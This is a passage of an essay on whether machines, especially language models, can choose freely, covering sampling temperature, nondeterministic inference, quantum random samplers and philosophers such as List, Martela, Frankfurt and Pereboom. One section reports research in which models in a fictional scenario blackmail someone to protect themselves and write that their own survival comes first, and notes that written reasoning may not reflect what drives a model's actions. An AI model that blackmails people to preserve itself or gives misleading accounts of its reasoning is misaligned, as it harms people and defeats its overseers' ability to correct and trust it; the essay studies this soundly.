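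As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of the top token rises towards 1. The formula can't use a temperature of exactly 0, because it would have to divide by zero, so at that setting software always takes the highest-scoring token. This method, called greedy decoding, needs no random number and always produces "Ana" in the example.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's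 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the result back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. The order of addition affects the total. Servers handle several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. A token's score can then depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and the answers diverge from there.

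A server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same outputs. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the explanation, held by many engineers, that outputs vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. When its researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed generation. In another test, 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the improved version of their method and 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into another program for running models.

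So if a model changes its answer at temperature 0, that is no reason to think its future was open. Other users' requests caused the change, much as Ana and Ben's haphazard calls made a rule-following robot's route look haphazard. These users also resemble the gerbil in Aaronson's example, because an engineer could remove their influence by giving the model its own server, without changing the network.

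### What a higher temperature adds

Raising the temperature makes the outputs' probabilities more even but never changes their order. In the example, "Ana" is exp(1/T) times as likely as "Ben" at temperature T, which is 7.4 times at a temperature of 0.5, 2.7 at 1 and 1.6 at 2. If the scores are the closest thing the model has to a preference about the visit, a higher temperature only makes its words follow that preference less closely.

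Over a longer text, an unlikely word can lead to a continuation that greedy decoding would never produce, which may be useful to someone who wants ten different stories. The network still scores possible next words in the same way, and a higher temperature gives it no new aims.

A person playing matching pennies tosses a coin because she has a reason to be unpredictable. A language model can be in a similar position when a user asks it to pick something at random, but it is bad at this. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) describes a test in which models had to give a random whole number from 0 to 10. Aligned models, which developers have trained further to behave as users want, strongly favoured 7. The base models they were made from came much closer to giving each number equally often.

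When the aligned models produced whole sequences, the numbers were more evenly distributed, but the models rarely repeated a number within a sequence. Ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10 would all be different only about once in 650 attempts. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, also found that models often gave nearly deterministic answers when asked for random numbers, and that the answers varied with the model and the language of the prompt.

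The sampler is working properly in these tests. If the network gives "7" a probability of 0.9, the sampler selects it nine times in ten. The network would have to score all eleven numbers equally to get a uniform result. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), powerful models do much better if they write out the steps of a pseudo-random generator or use a separate tool, though the first method takes a lot of computing. A model with such a tool could use chance for a purpose, as the player uses her coin, whereas the ordinary sampler acts on every token whether or not the task calls for chance.

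### Decisions that take many draws

A single word usually matters little, but some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 at every step. Only about 0.7 per cent of 500-token chains (0.99 to the power of 500) would consist entirely of top tokens. Two runs on the same question will therefore almost certainly differ somewhere. Most differences affect only the wording, but an early one can lead to a different answer.

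Researchers can measure this by cutting off a model's chain of thought after a sentence and having the model continue from there many times with new random numbers. Van Inwagen had to imagine God returning Alice to an earlier state, but anyone with a copy of a language model can actually return the model to one.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, whether an employer should interview a job candidate. They ran each prompt 100 times and selected eight for which the answer varied. For these eight, its answer was yes 46.3 per cent of the time on average. They then generated 500 chains of reasoning for each version of each résumé, and restarted every chain once from each sentence. Some kinds of sentence reliably changed the odds. For example, a remark that the candidate's previous job was more senior made a no much more likely.

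The sentence about seniority helps explain a "no" on a particular run, but only the random numbers explain why that sentence came up on that run and not on others. The same was true of the memory that led Müller and Briegel's cat to walk away. Macar and colleagues deliberately chose a model and prompts that gave varying answers, so these results don't show how often chance settles a model's decisions in general.

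An employer could also remove most of the chance by running the model 1,001 times and taking the majority verdict. If each run has a 46.3 per cent chance of a yes, the majority will say no about 99 per cent of the time. It would be odd to call the verdict of a single run freer, when the majority verdict matches the model's more probable answer far more reliably.

The draws that matter cluster at certain points in the chain. For *Thought Anchors* (2025), researchers collected 100 continuations from each point they tested in 20 written solutions, 10 correct and 10 incorrect. The proportion of correct answers rose or fell sharply at a few sentences where the reasoning changed direction. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that a model typically moves from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step. The reasoning it writes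 after that point doesn't change the probability of that answer. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss in performance.

Some steps that look like deliberation may therefore contribute nothing to the decision. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls these steps "decorative". To detect them, the researchers slightly alter the numbers in a step, ask the model for its final answer immediately, and check whether that answer changes.

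Macar and colleagues tested whether a model has to go along with a sentence once a random draw has put it into the chain of reasoning. They used a fictional scenario in which a model can protect itself by blackmailing somebody, and inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into its reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had little effect on whether it chose blackmail. Sentences that the model itself had produced at the same point on another run had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

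The model often ignored or soon overrode a sentence that didn't fit its reasoning. This is evidence of some control after the draw, and it makes the model more like Dennett's Jones than like the cat. But a sentence the sampler might easily have produced could also change the outcome completely.

The reasons a model writes down may also not be the ones that cause its actions. Four models in the blackmail scenario sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues could remove such statements by resampling between one and four times, and removing them hardly changed what the model did. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. In another test, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer. The hint made that answer more likely even in chains of thought that never mentioned it, and its influence usually built up gradually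 over many sentences. So we can't measure a model's control just by reading the reasons it gives.

### Quantum numbers in the sampler

Several groups have replaced a language model's seeded random number generator with a quantum one, or plan to. You et al. did so for security, and they measured speed and memory use but nothing related to choice. The typical time per token rose by 0.6 per cent, and the program used 7.7 megabytes more memory. Their device filled a store of 50 million random numbers in advance. Like certified numbers loaded into the care robot beforehand, these stored numbers leave the model's next word no more open than a seed does.

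Entropic Science's funding proposal, *double blind study comparing quantum random vs pseudo random llm token sampling*, would avoid this by generating a new quantum number for each token. The free will debate motivates the group, which mentions a hypothesis that observers, or living things, have some say in which of several possible quantum outcomes they experience. The group argues that ordinary language models have no such branching points, so quantum sampling would make them more like living systems.

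The group has a working prototype but no results yet. It wants at least 50 people to talk to a chatbot without knowing whether its random numbers are quantum or pseudo-random. The group would compare the variety of words and meanings in the conversations, and ask participants how creative, coherent and agentic the chatbot seemed and which version they thought they had used. If 50 participants guessed the version at random, about 25 would be right, and the chance of 33 or more being right would be less than 2 per cent.

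Even a result like that would have more ordinary explanations than a choice by the model. A quantum generator could be slightly biased, or its delays could reveal that it was in use. In a test by You and colleagues, the slowest 5 per cent of tokens took at least 21.3 milliseconds with the quantum generator, a threshold 59 per cent higher than with the ordinary one. Higher ratings for agency would be even weaker evidence, since a short video was enough to change what people attributed to language models.

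If the quantum numbers follow the standard probabilities and are independent of everything the model does, there should be no difference. In *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence*, Schilling proposes a similar comparison between two neural networks that are identical except for their random numbers. He concedes that there is no prior reason to expect one to do better, but argues that a positive result would be interesting for that reason, because it would suggest an unknown principle of order in nature.

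*On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators* (2019) reports one such comparison. Half of a set of small neural networks started with random weights from an ordinary processor, and the other half with random weights from a quantum processor. The study then compared how accurately the trained networks classified data. Accuracy is a sensible measure for engineers, but higher accuracy would not make a network freer.

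Amenti Labs' unfinished project, *QRNG Influence on LLM Outputs*, investigates whether a person can bias a model's words by directing an intention at the quantum generator. PostQuantum's *Quantum Snake Oil* argues that an effect of minds on quantum outcomes would require physicists to rewrite quantum mechanics, and that the evidence for it consists of tiny, unreplicated anomalies from one laboratory. Even if the effect were real, the person would gain some control over the text, but the model would not.

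Zhou, Leng and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious design in *Towards Conscious Artificial Intelligence*, using quantum states to represent the meanings of words. A word with several senses starts in a superposition of them. The surrounding words change the state, and a measurement selects one sense. The quantum circuit would therefore set the probabilities as well as make the draw. This would tie the outcome more closely to the context, but an ordinary language model's scores already depend on context. They propose to test how well the design distinguishes the senses of ambiguous words, which would measure language understanding rather than choice.

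### Martela's argument for free will in language-model agents

Some philosophers think that language models could have free will without relying on quantum physics. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, considers agents that combine a language model with a memory, a planner and a way of acting. Such an agent sets itself goals, breaks them into plans, and revises its tactics in response to what happens. His two examples are Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

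Martela concludes that both have functional free will, a notion he takes from Dennett and the philosopher Christian List. On this view, an agent has free will if it acts on intentions, has genuine alternatives and controls what it does. We judge this from outside, by asking whether we have to credit the agent with free will to make sense of its behaviour. Martela thinks we must do so to understand how the latest agents work and predict what they will do, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. Aaronson, by contrast, holds that an agent is not free if we can predict its behaviour well enough.

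Martela's argument doesn't depend on randomness. According to a ZME Science article based on an interview with him, an agent has alternatives if it can look ahead and deliberate between several real options, even if its actions have causes. The article describes controlled actions as "not random or externally coerced", so a random draw that overrode the agent's plans would count against its free will. If engineers ran Voyager's language model at temperature 0, Voyager could still set goals, compare plans and act on them, and Martela would have no reason to withdraw his conclusion.

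There is little evidence for a general claim about language-model agents. The Debrief points out that Martela looked at only these two systems, although he thinks his approach applies broadly. One of the two is also fictional, so it can help explain the conditions but can't show that any existing machine meets them.

His test may also be too easy to pass. Someone playing against a chess program predicts it best by treating it as an opponent that wants to win and chooses among its moves, yet few people would say the program has free will. Martela could reply that a chess program doesn't set its own goals, as Voyager does. But then his argument depends mostly on the goals, and we need to know whether Voyager really has any. An engineer who had the seed could run a copy of Voyager and predict everything it did in the same game without assuming anything about free will. Martela might say that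 the engineer could predict Voyager's behaviour without understanding it, since a printout of every calculation wouldn't show why it collected wood before it made a pickaxe.

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, raises a doubt about the first condition. She questions whether language models are agents at all, and argues for a narrower use of "agent", closer to the philosophical one, in which an agent is something that things can be "up to". Her paper isn't a reply to Martela, and a bare language model has none of the memory or planning he relies on. Still, describing a system's plans doesn't settle whether those plans are up to it.

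Martela doesn't think free will is enough for moral responsibility. He compares an AI agent to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible. He thinks the developer of a drone is likewise mainly responsible for what it does.

*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) also draws on Dennett to make a related case for language models, which it treats as deterministic from the start. Its criteria are whether a system responds to reasons and whether its behaviour fits certain values. A model with a fixed seed, or with no sampler at all, could meet both.

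## Could a machine choose with no randomness at all?

An engineer could remove the random draw from the care robot. When Ana and Ben call at the same time, the new software scores the urgency of each call and sends the robot to the person whose call scores higher. If Ana's call scores 8 and Ben's scores 5, the robot would go to Ana in all 1,000 replays.

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) that a machine would not need indeterministic algorithms or unpredictable behaviour to have free will. In his view, whether it has free will depends on whether we have good reasons to treat it as an agent that chooses when we explain what it does. List cites a survey of philosophers in which almost 60 per cent described themselves as compatibilists, meaning that they think free will is compatible with determinism.

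### The intentional stance

List's method comes from Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance towards the care robot predicts its behaviour from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the robot has beliefs and desires, and works out what it would sensibly do given them. If she assumes it believes that Ana has fallen and wants to reach whoever is in most danger, she will predict that it will go to Ana. If a laundry trolley blocks the corridor, she will expect the robot to look for another way round, even if she knows nothing about its motors or code.

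For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition. Many people think this makes agency depend too much on the observer. List therefore offers a second reading, on which successful explanations are evidence that a system is an agent but don't make it one. Similarly, a driving licence indicates that somebody can drive, but being able to drive isn't the same as having a licence.

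On the second reading, the evidence can be misleading. The self-moving marble was only a drawing, yet the people who watched it made good sense of its path by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

### List's three conditions

In List's account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. He thinks these conditions match the distinctions that judges draw. Someone who plans a crime with a clear head normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker who hurts somebody does not.

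An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things should be or rank the options. Critics doubt that language models have either, because a model may give inconsistent answers to different users. List replies that this is largely an empirical question and cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encoded places and dates. That is some evidence that the models represent the world internally, which they would need to do to have beliefs, but representing the world doesn't give a model desires.

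List argues that the second condition comes with the first. When political scientists explain a person's vote by her beliefs and desires, they assume that she had several parties to choose from, compared them and chose one. If the best explanation of a machine's behavior has this form, it also assumes that the machine has options. Such explanations are useful because people usually want to know why a machine did one thing rather than another, for example why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. The robot without a draw went to Ana rather than Ben because her call scored 8 and his scored 5. A choice settled by a photon would have no contrastive explanation of this kind.

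Causal control requires that the agent's intentional states make the difference to what it does. List's example is raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. He would not have raised it if he hadn't intended to vote yes, and he would raise it again in other similar circumstances if he had the same intention.

The new robot passes both tests if we count its ranking as an intentional state. If it had not ranked Ana first, it would not have gone to her, and if it ranks her first tomorrow, it will go to her again, even with a lower battery and a busier corridor. The robot with the beam splitter fails the second test, because on about three evenings in ten it ranks Ana first but goes to Ben. So by List's standard, the engineer gave the robot more control by removing the draw.

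### Predictable choices

List dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else at restaurants. Friends who know this can predict his order because they understand his reasons, but he still makes a choice and still has the capacity to choose otherwise.

A harder case is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have refused to recant his criticism of the Church with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett used the story to argue that an act can be free even if the agent had no alternative. List thinks Luther did have an alternative, because he could have recanted by abandoning his values, though he was not prepared to do that.

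Other people feel that a free agent must at least be able to defy a prediction. The physicist Mark Hadley designed a deterministic program with this ability. In an article for The Conversation, he points out that a right-handed person almost always signs her name with her right hand, but can use her left if somebody challenges her. He would test a visiting alien by challenging it to do something useless or even slightly harmful, such as putting its hand near a flame. His program pursues goals in the ordinary way, but has the added goal of asserting its independence. In *Free Will and Physics*, Hadley (2005) writes that "We have created a computer with Free Will" and describes the key part as an algorithm that recognises attempts to predict its responses and tends to resist them.

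The care robot could have the same feature. Suppose its software adds 4 points to the other resident's score whenever somebody predicts a visit aloud. Ana has 8 points and Ben has 5. Ana says the robot is bound to come to her first, which raises Ben's score to 9, so the robot goes to Ben. If Ana had chest pain and a score of 12, the robot would go to her even after her prediction.

This imitates what the right-handed person does, but anyone who knows the rule can still predict the robot, either by allowing for the 4 points or by keeping quiet. Hadley would not object, because in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* he set out to model the observable phenomenon of free will, and he thinks there is no evidence for the indeterministic kind. He also calls it inconceivable that any test could tell an undetermined agent from a complicated automaton. But his challenge is a poor test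 of choice, since a person who keeps using her right hand because she finds the challenge silly has also chosen, just as List has when he orders his usual drink.

### One agent-level state, two possible visits

List accepts that free will needs alternative possibilities, so he has to explain how a deterministic machine could have any. He argues that what is possible for the machine depends on the level at which we describe it.

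Suppose a machine has two detailed physical states, m1 and m2. State m1 always leads to act A, and m2 always leads to act B. Both realise the same agent-level state, M, which means the machine has the same beliefs and desires in either case. Both acts are therefore possible given M, even though the machine's rules fix every physical step.

The earlier care robot, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, uses a seeded toy generator that keeps the last number in memory and computes the next one from it. A description of the robot as an agent would include its records and weights but not the stored number.

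| Number in memory | Next number | Agent-level state | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (m1) | 22 | M | Ana (A) |
| 56 (m2) | 83 | M | Ben (B) |

Since 70 of the 100 possible numbers lead to Ana, the best agent-level theory gives her a probability of 0.7, even though nothing in the robot happens by chance.

A natural objection is that the theory only leaves out a detail. On an evening when the memory holds 15, an engineer who checks it can see that the robot will go to Ana, and ignoring the number doesn't make a visit to Ben any more possible.

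List answers that the detail was never part of the agent level. Someone who explains a vote by the voter's reasons doesn't need to mention her neurons. He also holds that we should accept as real whatever our best explanations require, which is why physicists believe in quarks. So if the best explanation of an agent requires alternatives, those alternatives are facts about the agent, not gaps in our knowledge.

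This is more convincing for people than for the care robot, since any engineer can read the number in its memory, and nobody can explain a particular visit without that number. Openness at a higher level is also common. If we describe a coin only as "tossed", it can land either way, even if its exact motion fixes the result. List agrees that his point about levels applies to all sorts of systems, so the coin must lack freedom because it isn't an agent.

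The luck objection also applies at the agent level. If M leaves both visits open, nothing in M explains why the robot went to Ana rather than Ben. The number 15 explains it, but has no more to do with the robot's wants than a photon does. The robot that compares urgency scores has excellent control but only one possible visit, because its agent-level state includes the scores of 8 and 5. List could say that this robot's alternatives are the visits its software compares. That is a reasonable use of "alternatives", but it differs from the sense in which M leaves two visits open, and it doesn't need the argument about levels.

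### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's consequence argument is the most widely discussed reason to think that determinism rules out alternatives of any kind. Cyr and Gilley (2025) use it to test List's theory in *No Easy Compatibilism*.

Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, L the laws of nature, and Q the statement that the robot goes to Ana tonight. "Nobody has a choice about a statement" means that the statement is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. The argument uses two rules. Rule Alpha lets us infer that nobody has a choice about anything logically necessary. Rule Beta lets us infer that nobody has a choice about q when nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about the fact that if p is true, then q is true.

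1. If determinism is true, then P and L together logically guarantee Q.
2. It is therefore logically necessary that if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true.
3. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about the statement in step 2.
4. Nobody has a choice about P, because it concerns the distant past.
5. By Beta, from steps 3 and 4, nobody has a choice about the fact that if L is true, Q is true.
6. Nobody has a choice about L, because it states the laws of nature.
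7. By Beta, from steps 5 and 6, nobody has a choice about Q.

"Nobody" includes the robot, its engineers and Ana. Any true statement about what a person does could replace Q, so if the argument works, it applies to human choices in a deterministic world as much as to the robot's visit.

Compatibilists who want to keep alternatives have to deny that the past and the laws of nature both limit what an agent is free to do. Some say that an agent may be free to do otherwise even though the past would then have been different, and others say the same about the laws. Neither group thinks that anybody can change the past or break a law. Cyr and Gilley still see a drawback in both positions, because most people think that what has already happened and how nature works limit their freedom.

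The rules have critics too. *A timid response to the consequence argument* (2023) argues that the argument's inference principle lacks good support. Dennett and Christopher Taylor claimed that the argument depends on an invalid rule. Gustafsson (2020) replied in *Dennett and Taylor’s alleged refutation of the Consequence Argument* that their objection fails against a more standard version of the argument. Taylor and Dennett then announced a rebuttal in *Lovers of the Consequence argument*.

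List (2019), in *What’s wrong with the consequence argument*, objects instead that the argument commits a category mistake by mixing statements about physics with statements about what agents have a choice about. Cyr and Gilley see nothing wrong with mixing the two. Someone can have a choice about whether there is beer in the fridge, and by pressing a button she might have a choice about whether there is an electron in the collider at CERN.

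They also show how to avoid mixing the levels. Let Q describe only the positions of the robot's particles at five past nine. If nobody has a choice about those positions, and the positions guarantee that the robot is in Ana's room, then nobody has a choice about the robot being there either. List can't easily deny that the positions guarantee this, because on his own theory the agent level never varies without some physical variation.

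Cyr and Gilley add that a state like M could have come about through m2, but it actually came about through m1. With the same laws, the robot could have started from m2 only if the past had been different. So List has to give up either the fixed past or the fixed laws, and they complain that he doesn't say so or explain why his theory is better than older ones that also give up one of these.

They seem to be right about the drawback. How serious it is depends on what we want alternatives for. If we want to know how the robot would respond to a more urgent call from Ben, we have to consider evenings that differ from this one, so there is no point in requiring the same past down to the last particle. But talk of levels doesn't help if we want to know whether this very evening could have ended differently.

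### Chess programs and thermostats

If free will requires so little, a thermostat might have it. We could say that it believes the room is at 17 degrees, wants it at 20, and chooses to switch on the heating. A chess program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, which looks very much like choosing.

List denies that either has free will, because we can explain both equally well without mentioning agency. A mechanical rule describes everything the thermostat does, and a fixed function maps each chess position to the next. He would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as an agent explained its behavior better than not doing so. The care robot also fails this test, despite its excellent control, because one line of code explains whom it visits. An AI system might pass if it were too complex to explain in practice without referring to beliefs and goals.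 Martela, who applied the three conditions to language-model agents, thinks some already pass.

The chess program is a harder case than the thermostat. A table of positions and replies would be far too long for anyone to use, and a shorter description has to include the rule that the program takes the move with the best score. List concedes in a note that this may reintroduce choice under another name.

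List also changed the wording of his test. In the abstract of the 2024 version, he asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as a choosing agent. By August 2025, he asked only for "good explanatory reasons" to do so. A chess player has good reasons to treat the program as an opponent that wants to win, even if she could in theory manage without viewing it that way. The newer wording therefore makes it harder to rule out the program as a choosing agent.

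On either wording, the result seems to depend on what we can explain. Suppose researchers found a short mechanical account of everything a complex AI system does. The system would then fail List's test, although the system itself had not changed. On Dennett's definition, it would have stopped being free. List can avoid this by treating the account as evidence that the system was never free. But then he has to accept that neuroscientists could in principle make the same discovery about people.

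### Free will without consciousness or blame

List keeps free will separate from consciousness. A being that felt nothing could meet his three conditions if it behaved exactly like a person. Having experiences would not be enough to meet them if the being never did anything. He thinks companies can have free will too, because they pursue goals and choose between options, though few people think a company feels anything.

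To be morally responsible, a system needs the capacity for moral thought as well as free will. List says non-human animals arguably lack that capacity, even though they can choose.

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, Gholami and Hosseini (2026) object to both separations. They argue that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to choose and adapt without human intervention, which self-driving cars already have. Strong free will, they say, requires an agent to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. A care robot that finds a quicker way to Ana would be autonomous, but to have strong free will it would have to be able to conclude that comfort matters more than speed and change its aims accordingly. They think it could do this only if it were conscious and had emotions such as guilt and pride, because otherwise it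 could not care about any value. Moral responsibility would require sensitivity to norms as well.

Part of Gholami and Hosseini's case is that a machine's developers supply its goals. They also accuse List of treating beliefs and desires as convenient summaries that cause nothing. That is hard to reconcile with his account of control, in which the intention to vote yes causes the arm to go up. Their evidence about emotions comes from experiments like those at Georgia State, which show only what people think free will requires. So the main disagreement is whether an agent can revise its goals for a reason without feeling that anything matters. Gholami and Hosseini need an argument for their answer that doesn't rely on what most people assume.

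Gholami and Hosseini worry that a developer whose machine has hurt somebody will say that "the system decided, not us". List's theory doesn't support this excuse, because a system can have free will in his sense and bear no responsibility. But the developer may well use the phrase "free will" without that qualification. To prevent this, Gholami and Hosseini would call present systems autonomous and hold designers, operators and institutions responsible for what those systems do.

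### Neither determinism nor chance

Sceptics such as the philosopher Derk Pereboom think that neither people nor machines have free will. They hold that an agent whose acts follow from the distant past lacks the control that blame requires, and that adding chance doesn't supply it.

Botting (2014) claims in *Consequence Arguments* that arguments parallel to the consequence argument show free will to be just as incompatible with indeterminism as with determinism. Such an argument about the robot with the photon might start from the fact that nobody has a choice about the distant past, the laws of nature or which detector clicks. Together these guarantee the visit, so by the consequence argument's own rules nobody has a choice about the visit. A libertarian could reply that a person does have a choice about an undetermined event when it is her own decision, but that is much harder to say about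 a click in a detector.

List thinks sceptics set the standard too high. If control over an action required control over everything that shaped the agent's character, no court could hold anybody responsible. He adds that economics, history and the other human sciences explain people as agents who choose, and that without this assumption we would have to explain them much as we explain the movement of air molecules.

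A sceptic about blame doesn't have to go that far. Pereboom can agree that people weigh their options and act on their reasons, and that a court has good grounds for stopping someone who is dangerous. But he denies that anyone deserves to suffer for what they did. Courts assume otherwise, but that doesn't show they are right. He could also accept nearly everything List says about a machine that chooses. If the care robot left Ben in pain because its software scored his calls too low, List and Pereboom would both want an engineer to correct the scoring, and neither would blame the robot. List would excuse it because it can't think about right and wrong, whereas Pereboom would also excuse a human nurse who did the same.

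## What would make a machine's wants its own?

In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) counts something as an agent if it can choose and control what it does for its own purposes or reasons. The care robot plainly acts on purposes. It goes to Ana before Ben because an engineer told it to count falls. It is unclear whether any of those purposes are its own.

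A machine could have wants in at least three senses. A programmer may give it a goal, such as going to whoever has the higher urgency score. Training may also give it a preference that nobody wrote down, as when a nurse's rewards make a learning robot more likely to visit Ana. Or it may have an interest, meaning that events can go well or badly for it. A houseplant has an interest in water but no stored goal, although some philosophers think only beings that can feel have interests. A chess program has the goal of checkmate, but losing does it no harm. Likewise, if the care robot reaches Ana too late, she suffers but the robot is not harmed.

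### Wanting to have the want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts who crave a drug and take it. One hates his addiction and wishes that his desire to stay clean would win. The other is glad to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Each has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves him. The willing addict has made his craving his own, while the unwilling addict experiences his as an alien force. Frankfurt called a being with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he thought young children and all non-human animals were wantons.

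The care robot is a wanton at best, because it has no view on whether falls should matter. Engineers could try to give it one. Suppose the robot has learned to go to whoever presses the button most often. A second program compares its visits with a rule that the risk of injury should decide whom it visits, and lowers the weight on button presses until the visits fit the rule. The robot now has something with the structure of a second-order volition.

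But the engineer wrote the second rule too. The philosopher Gary Watson raised the general problem in 1975. A second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the craving, and adding a third-order desire raises the same question. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with a desire and then has no need to appeal to higher-order ones. This may describe how people stop questioning their desires, but a checking program also stops somewhere, and nobody would take that as proof that the robot had made the rule its own.

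Frankfurt didn't think it mattered where a person's desires came from. He thought that either determinism or chance could conceivably give some people the will they want to have. So on his view a random event could produce a machine whose wants were its own, but only by giving it the right structure, which an engineer could also install on purpose.

### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask how an agent's behaviour would change if its reasons changed. Roughly, they require the process that produces the act to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and to be capable of acting on at least one good reason to do otherwise.

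The robot does fairly well within its job. It would go to Ben if he had chest pain, and back to Ana if hers were worse. But if Ana calls out that she only wants her curtains closed and that Ben should go first, the software can't record this, so the robot comes to her anyway. A robot that used a language model to interpret what Ana says could do better.

Even a responsive machine might be responding to somebody else's reasons. A satellite navigation system takes account of traffic, closed roads and a dislike of motorways, but these are all the driver's reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add that the process must be the agent's own. In their theory, an agent makes the process its own by coming to see itself as the source of what it does and as a fair target for praise and blame. The care robot has no view of itself, so it doesn't meet this condition.

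List discusses a simpler objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that present machines mostly act when people tell them to. A self-driving car stays parked until somebody gives it a destination, so Nyholm would call the trip a collaboration that a human starts and supervises. List replies that a machine can be an agent while it is active, even if it is inactive at other times, as a hibernating animal is. He adds that a military drone could watch a coastline for a long time and respond to threats that nobody had defined in advance. This is a good answer to the objection about initiative, but the drone still watches the coast because somebody else wanted it watched, however flexibly it responds.

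List also compares machines with companies. He cites Kendy Hess, who argues that companies act from reasons-responsive mechanisms of their own, so they are not puppets of outside forces. If she is right, a robot's decision process could still be its own even though people built every part of it.

### Where the want came from

In Pereboom's four-case argument, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In every case he endorses the desire he acts on and would have held back if his reasons had been different enough. The cases differ only in why he reasons selfishly, and each has a rough equivalent for the robot.

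| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | A similar care robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists alter his brain states when he deliberates | An engineer alters the urgency scores by radio during each decision |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | An engineer wrote the scoring rule at the factory |
| 3 | His community trained him strictly as a child | A nurse's rewards shaped the scores |
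| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world | Ordinary causes, such as a damaged memory chip, produced the scores |

Most people would not blame Plum in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't to blame in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what Plum does in all four cases.

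Some compatibilists reply that the cases differ in relevant ways. In the first case, the interference may be so close that Plum no longer acts at all, and in the first two, other people control him on purpose. Pereboom answers the second point by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by accident and has the same effects on Plum, who still doesn't seem responsible. The philosopher Michael McKenna starts instead with the fourth case, where Plum is an ordinary man and it is at least an open question whether he is responsible. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, he argues, the question should stay open in the first case too.

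The argument is about blame, and a want can be somebody's own even if she doesn't deserve blame for acting on it. But the argument is a problem for anyone who says that a robot's wants can't be its own because a designer supplied them. Nobody chooses their genes or their parents. A woman may become a nurse because her parents brought her up to care for the sick, yet we don't say that the wish to help her patients is really her parents' wish. If the robot's wants weren't its own just because they came from other people's plans, the nurse's wish wouldn't be her own either.

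Unlike the robot, the nurse also wants sleep, money and time with her friends, and she may find that she hates hospitals and leave. The want her upbringing gave her has had to compete with others, whereas nothing in the robot competes with the rule about falls. Perhaps who supplied an agent's first wants matters less than whether the agent can revise them. Ownership would then be a matter of degree, as Potter thinks agency is. In his example, somebody who steals bread because his family has no other food has less control over the situation than somebody who steals it for fun.

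### Having something at stake

In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), the biologist Keith Farnsworth writes that a free agent needs more than one option that it might really take, an internal way of choosing among them that isn't merely random, and a self to do the choosing. He writes that present robots fail mainly because of "their lack of being a Kantian whole" (quoted in List).

Immanuel Kant observed that the parts of a living thing exist both for the sake of the whole and by means of it. For example, a bacterium's membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes make the materials that repair the membrane. If either stops working, the cell loses both. We can say what the membrane is for without mentioning anyone outside the cell.

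The care robot's parts also have functions, but those functions come from the people who built and use it. The parts don't make or repair one another. When its charge runs low, the robot drives to its dock, a little like an animal looking for food. But a starved cell falls apart, while a robot with a flat battery stays intact and will work again next month if somebody plugs it in. Neven's machine, which uses error correction to protect its happy state, would still depend on engineers to replace its parts.

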